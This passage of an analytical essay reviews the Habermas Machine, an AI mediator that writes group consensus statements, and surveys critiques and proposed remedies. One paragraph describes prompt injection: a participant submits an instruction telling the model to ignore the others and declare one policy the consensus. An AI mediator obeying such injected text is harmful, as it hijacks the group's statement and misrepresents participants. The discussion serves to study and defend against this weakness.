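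Tessler and colleagues also checked whether bias in the statements affected how people's beliefs changed, and found no statistical relationship. This result fits the same explanation, and is some evidence that the machine wasn't steering groups by favoring one side's opinions, at least as far as embeddings can detect.

Chooi and colleagues point out a further limit of the measure, that the minority's influence holds only on average across the experiments. With an average weight of 0.36, individual statements can still ignore a dissenter entirely, as the 2022 statement about house prices did. The measure also can't properly account for a new compromise, like the one on turnout, that comes from none of the original opinions.

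### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the participants had volunteered through a research platform, so the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the demographics of the UK. The Sortition Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies with members chosen by lot, helped recruit them. These participants worked in small groups on nine questions.

The machine performed about as well as it had with the earlier participants, and group agreement rose again. Because many groups discussed the same questions, Tessler and colleagues could also check whether separate groups shifted in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions, but none on Brexit. When asked about polarized topics such as Brexit at the 2025 talk, Tessler said that deeply entrenched issues had remained largely unaffected.

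A shared shift is more useful to a national assembly than convergence within each group. If half the groups converge on yes and the other half on no, the assembly is no closer to a decision. But a shared shift doesn't necessarily mean that the groups found the same arguments convincing. If 60% of the population supports a policy, a random group of five has a majority in favor about 68% of the time. If each group then moves toward its own majority, most groups move toward support, and the assembly ends up favoring the policy more strongly than it did at the start. On an evenly split question, these movements would cancel out, so people may have changed their views even if there is no shared shift.

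Participants in the event also heard no expert testimony, a standard part of a citizens' assembly, and the machine worked only from what they already believed. Members of the Irish assembly that began in 2016, for example, heard from a range of experts before they made recommendations.

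## Objections, and what the authors answer

### Whether it is deliberation

For deliberative democrats, a political decision is legitimate when free and equal citizens have argued about it in public and given each other reasons. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never did this. Palomo Hernández notes that each participant acts four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate statements, always alone, and concludes that this is not a deliberative process. In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra compares the process to putting people in separate pods where they can talk only to the machine. He thinks the machine avoids the friction that is most valuable to democracy, because disagreements and emotional reactions show people what the others care about.

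The Communications of the ACM essay also objects that the 2024 study measured whether people endorsed the statements but not whether they came to trust or respect each other. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints. They leave open whether a group needs trust and empathy to write a good proposal or to stick to it later. They add that a policy affects many people who will never attend a meeting, so the benefits of talking in person have to be weighed against the disadvantage to everyone left out. That trade seems reasonable for a public consultation, but it is a poor one for neighbors in a dispute, who have to go on living next to each other.

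Palomo Hernández's deeper objection is that deliberation is supposed to help people work out what they should want, whereas the machine treats each written opinion as evidence of an existing preference and searches for the text that best satisfies the group. Part of this criticism targets the utilitarian rule used in 2022. The Habermas Machine replaced that rule with a ranked vote, but a ranked vote also takes preferences as given.

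Some participants did change their views, which seems to count against the objection. Palomo Hernández attributes the change to an algorithm's prediction of what people would find acceptable, since the participants had exchanged no arguments. But the group statements contain reasons that participants wrote, so people may have persuaded each other indirectly. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the published results cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that nobody minded.

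Flechtner suggests that the Deliberative Reason Index could help. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a few dozen considerations, such as whether a tax would hurt poorer families, and rank a few policies. Researchers then calculate, for each pair of participants, the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. If every pair correlates at 0.6 on considerations and 0.4 on policies, the index is 0.6. Two people who want opposite policies can still score well if they disagree as much about the considerations. The index rose by about 0.10 on average in twelve citizens' assemblies, which gives a benchmark for the Habermas Machine.

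The new data in Flechtner's paper are less directly relevant to the Habermas Machine. They come from 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, in which the index rose by only about 0.03 even when the prompt spelled out the norms of deliberation. The Habermas Machine drafts statements from human opinions and humans rank the results, so the models don't deliberate with each other.

### Agreement as a target

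The name "Habermas Machine" has also drawn an objection. In Habermas's theory, people who argue in good faith must be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way. Palomo Hernández points out that this condition on how people argue doesn't imply that they will or should agree. In 2022 Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable." The machine is designed to produce agreement, so a discussion that ends with the parties seeing that their positions are irreconcilable counts as a failure. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems in a consensus generator, including what kind of agreement it yields and whom that agreement morally includes.

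Tessler and colleagues answer that the aim is common ground, a linguistics term for the claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them. For example, a committee can accept a budget forecast during a meeting even if some members doubt it. On this account, the output could be a statement of shared values, but it could also be a summary of where the group agrees and disagrees, which could serve as the agenda for the next meeting. They add that the machine's outputs are proposals, which people may criticize, revise or reject.

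This is a good description of what such a system could do, but the 2024 system was built for something narrower. Its statements were of the "We believe" kind, as the 2026 paper acknowledges. The reward model was trained to predict which of two statements a person would rank higher, and the drafting model was trained on statements that readers rated as high quality. Neither was trained to describe a disagreement accurately. Suppose four people in a group of five favor a policy, and the machine drafts one statement supporting it and another saying the group is divided. If the four prefer the statement that supports their side, it wins 4 to 1, even though the other describes the group better.

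The procedure also gave participants little chance to reject the statements. A ranked vote produces a winner even if everyone dislikes all the options, and the last vote was between the initial statement and the revised one. Participants could not vote for having no group statement, although that option would be easy to add to the ballot. If common ground doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs, the rise in group agreement isn't evidence that the machine found common ground. Palomo Hernández is therefore right about the system DeepMind tested, but the criticism doesn't rule out a version with different training and a different ballot.

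Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, sketches a system in which every draft would have to include a line naming the unresolved conflicts of value. Participants could see which opinions probably lay behind each clause, challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and veto the result. To check whether an opinion really influenced a clause, the system would generate the clause again without that opinion, much as Bakker et al. (2022) did with whole statements. The paper presents only a design and a plan for evaluating it, so it is unknown whether participants would use these powers.

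### Whose views the machine predicts well

The simulated election gives every ballot equal weight, but the reward model predicts the ballots and may predict some of them badly. Tessler and colleagues compare this to an election in which some voters get a confusing ballot paper. They expect the risk to be greatest for underrepresented groups, people who struggle to express their views, and those who write in nonstandard English. If the model predicted four members of a group well and could only guess at the fifth, the fifth ballot would be close to random but would count as much as the others.

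The authors doubt that any model will predict preferences perfectly. They suggest that the count could allow for the model's uncertainty, that the system could ask a clarifying question when its prediction for someone is uncertain, and that participants could see their predicted rankings and correct them. The machine's similar results with the demographically representative sample are mildly reassuring. But an average over a whole sample can hide poor predictions for a small group, and the authors call for tests on specific groups.

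The right to correct the machine is also weak protection if few people use it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users, who can edit anything their agent has written. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions had ever revised one. People taking part in a fifteen-minute session would probably pay more attention than these absent users.

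### A thousand opinions

Anyone can read five opinions and see whether the statement is fair, but almost nobody will read a thousand, so a model could invent or drop an opinion without anyone noticing. Tessler and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They also warn that optimizing for endorsement in a large group may produce short, bland statements.

Low and colleagues, who include Michiel Bakker from the two DeepMind studies, found signs of this problem when they compared ten ways of writing one statement across ten deliberations. AI agents wrote the opinions. The researchers used two language models to judge whether each statement represented each agent's views better than one written with a simple prompt, and to score how actionable it was from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

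| Method | Preferred to the simple prompt (GPT judge, Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge, Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 50%, 50% by definition | 1.8, 1.4 |
| Agents write and rank candidates, Schulze count | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Prompt asking for specifics | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both as representative and as actionable as possible, but the size of the trade-off depends on which model is the judge. With GPT, the statement written to be specific scores far lower than the Schulze winner on representativeness (26% against 62%). With Claude, it scores only slightly lower (87% against 93%). The study covered ten deliberations and had no human raters, so it can't show which judge is right.

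*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that summaries of 1,000 opinions served self-described minorities worse. It also tested 18 prompted models on sets of 10 to 300 opinions. Scores improved up to about 100 opinions and then leveled off. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for self-described minorities was up to 0.08 for the question about tariffs and about 0.02 for the one about AI. The overall scores of the best and worst models were less than 0.1 apart, so the tariff gap is roughly the difference between a good summarizer and a bad one.

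The researchers also used text embeddings to find unusual opinions, regardless of whether their writers felt outnumbered. The summaries scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on representing these opinions, compared with a difference of 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The two kinds of minority barely overlapped, because people who felt outnumbered had often written ordinary opinions and people with unusual arguments often didn't realize it. A mediator that protected only self-declared minorities would therefore miss many of the people whom summaries underrepresent. The scores came from a model trained on human ratings, and they correlated with those ratings at about 0.48. This is much better than the chatbots the researchers tried as judges, but the scores can still be quite inaccurate.

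### Merging statements in stages

Tessler and colleagues propose splitting up large deliberations to make them checkable. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then merge these statements ten at a time, and merge the ten results into one. The machine would write 111 statements in all, each from only ten texts. Residents could read their own table's statement and check how much of it remained after each merger. Tessler and colleagues also suggest training models to criticize summaries, because earlier research found that such criticism helped people spot more flaws.

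The 2026 paper presents merging in stages as a proposal that still needs testing, and good statements from each table may not combine into a good final one. If residents are seated at random, a view held by 30% of them will have a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If each table's statement simply took the majority's side, that view would enter the second stage with 5% of the statements and would probably disappear there. The Habermas Machine favors majorities less than this, since in small groups it gave minority opinions at least their share of weight on average. But each additional merger could drop a view, and the experiments covered only the first stage.

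### Participants who misstate their views

The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think. Tessler and colleagues concede that misstated opinions could skew the result, that the system's complexity makes the effect hard to predict, and that people might learn to manipulate the system through repeated use. A participant might gain by posing as a dissenter in the critique round, since revised statements gave minority opinions more than their share of weight. The authors call for adversarial testing and for rules that reward honesty.

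Cruder attacks require no understanding of the voting rule. A participant can submit an instruction to the model instead of an opinion, for example to ignore everyone else and declare one policy the consensus. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists such instructions, including some to promote a policy at all costs and others to argue that the issue is too divisive for any consensus.

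In a group of five, people would probably notice a hijacked statement and vote it down. Merging in stages would confine a lone attacker to one table at first, but it might help an organized group. If every stage followed the majority, 216 people out of 1,000 could decide the outcome by placing six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The organizers would therefore have to assign tables at random.

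### Several statements in place of one

Another remedy is to produce several statements instead of one. In generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, the output is a slate of statements that together represent a population's different views, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains. If 100 people are to get a slate of five, each statement represents 20 people, so any 20 who share a view have a claim to one of the five. The method looks for a statement that 20 of the people would strongly support, adds it to the slate, sets those 20 aside as represented, and repeats the search among the other 80.

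If there is only one statement, proportionality protects only views that the whole group shares, so it does not protect a lone dissenter. Blair and Larson extend it to that case with a lottery over possible statements, in which a fifth of the group has a claim to a fifth of the probability. They look for a lottery in which no subgroup could use only its own share to make one of its members better off on average without making another worse off. This is fair before the draw, but the group still ends up with one statement, which may suit some members badly.

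A slate avoids presenting a divided public as united. It comes close to the second kind of common ground in the authors' reply, a map of where people agree and disagree. But it leaves the decision to someone else, and it relies on a model to predict how people would react to statements they haven't seen. Flechtner doubts that current models can do this well on contested questions, where a slate would be most useful.

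### Whether it addresses the right problem

Even a perfect mediator would help democracies only if they suffer because citizens fail to agree. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik question whether they do in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary in the issue of Science that carried the Habermas Machine paper. According to Ball's *Critical mass*, they argue that anyone who wants to stop democracies from eroding must pay as much attention to institutions, voting rules and political elites as to ordinary citizens. Better statements of what citizens think will not stop a government that rigs elections or ignores the courts. Ball also describes a study in the same issue that supports their point. It found several ways to reduce hostility between supporters of different parties, but these did not necessarily reduce support for political violence or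 undemocratic practices.

Palomo Hernández adds that the procedure leaves out the organizations that connect small forums to mass politics, such as parties and unions. People take part as isolated individuals, on questions that a language model wrote from the designers' examples. The examples included whether horoscopes are good for people, but Palomo Hernández notes that they did not include whether to regulate large technology companies. Zaghouani reports a related criticism, that such technological fixes depoliticize disagreement by replacing political action with optimized text. Palomo Hernández concedes that the machine could work just as well on questions that participants chose, so the complaint about questions applies more to the experiments than to the machine.

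The objection to Google's ownership is harder to dismiss. Palomo Hernández suspects that the research serves as marketing for Google by making AI look beneficial and weakening demands for regulation. This is speculation about motives, and even if true, it wouldn't make the results wrong. Control is the stronger concern. Rival parties can recount the ballots in an ordinary election, but here a company's model fills them in, and outsiders can't easily check why it filled in a particular ballot as it did. DeepMind has published the questions and data from the 2024 study, which helps researchers check the experiments but wouldn't by itself let citizens audit a live system. Tessler and colleagues list who should train and deploy such a mediator as an open question.

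The authors make a more modest case for the tool than critics sometimes assume. They argue that many institutions make poor decisions because they don't know what the people affected think, and that finding out is slow. Their example is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. After objections that the old rules were unfair, repeated consultations with patients, doctors and others led to a new formula with ten variables. Many doctors and patients praised it, but the process took 20 years.

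The authors think the most practical early uses are local, in university governance, neighborhood associations and school boards. A human facilitator could also edit a first draft written by the machine. On a larger scale, they suggest using it to improve the fact-checking notes that users write on social media or to add written proposals to deliberative polls, in which a representative sample discusses an issue before answering a survey. More speculatively, the machine could help people negotiate the text of a party platform, a law or an international agreement. Some of these uses would give parties and other organizations a role again, which partly answers Palomo Hernández's objection.

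But the kidney consultation worked because the institution was willing to change its rules, and the machine can't make an unwilling institution do the same. The experiments also gave participants no power over any policy, so they had little reason to bargain hard, misrepresent their views or organize against the result. Tessler and colleagues say they don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, whether taking part would make them feel better represented, or whether trust in the machine could survive a political fight over it.
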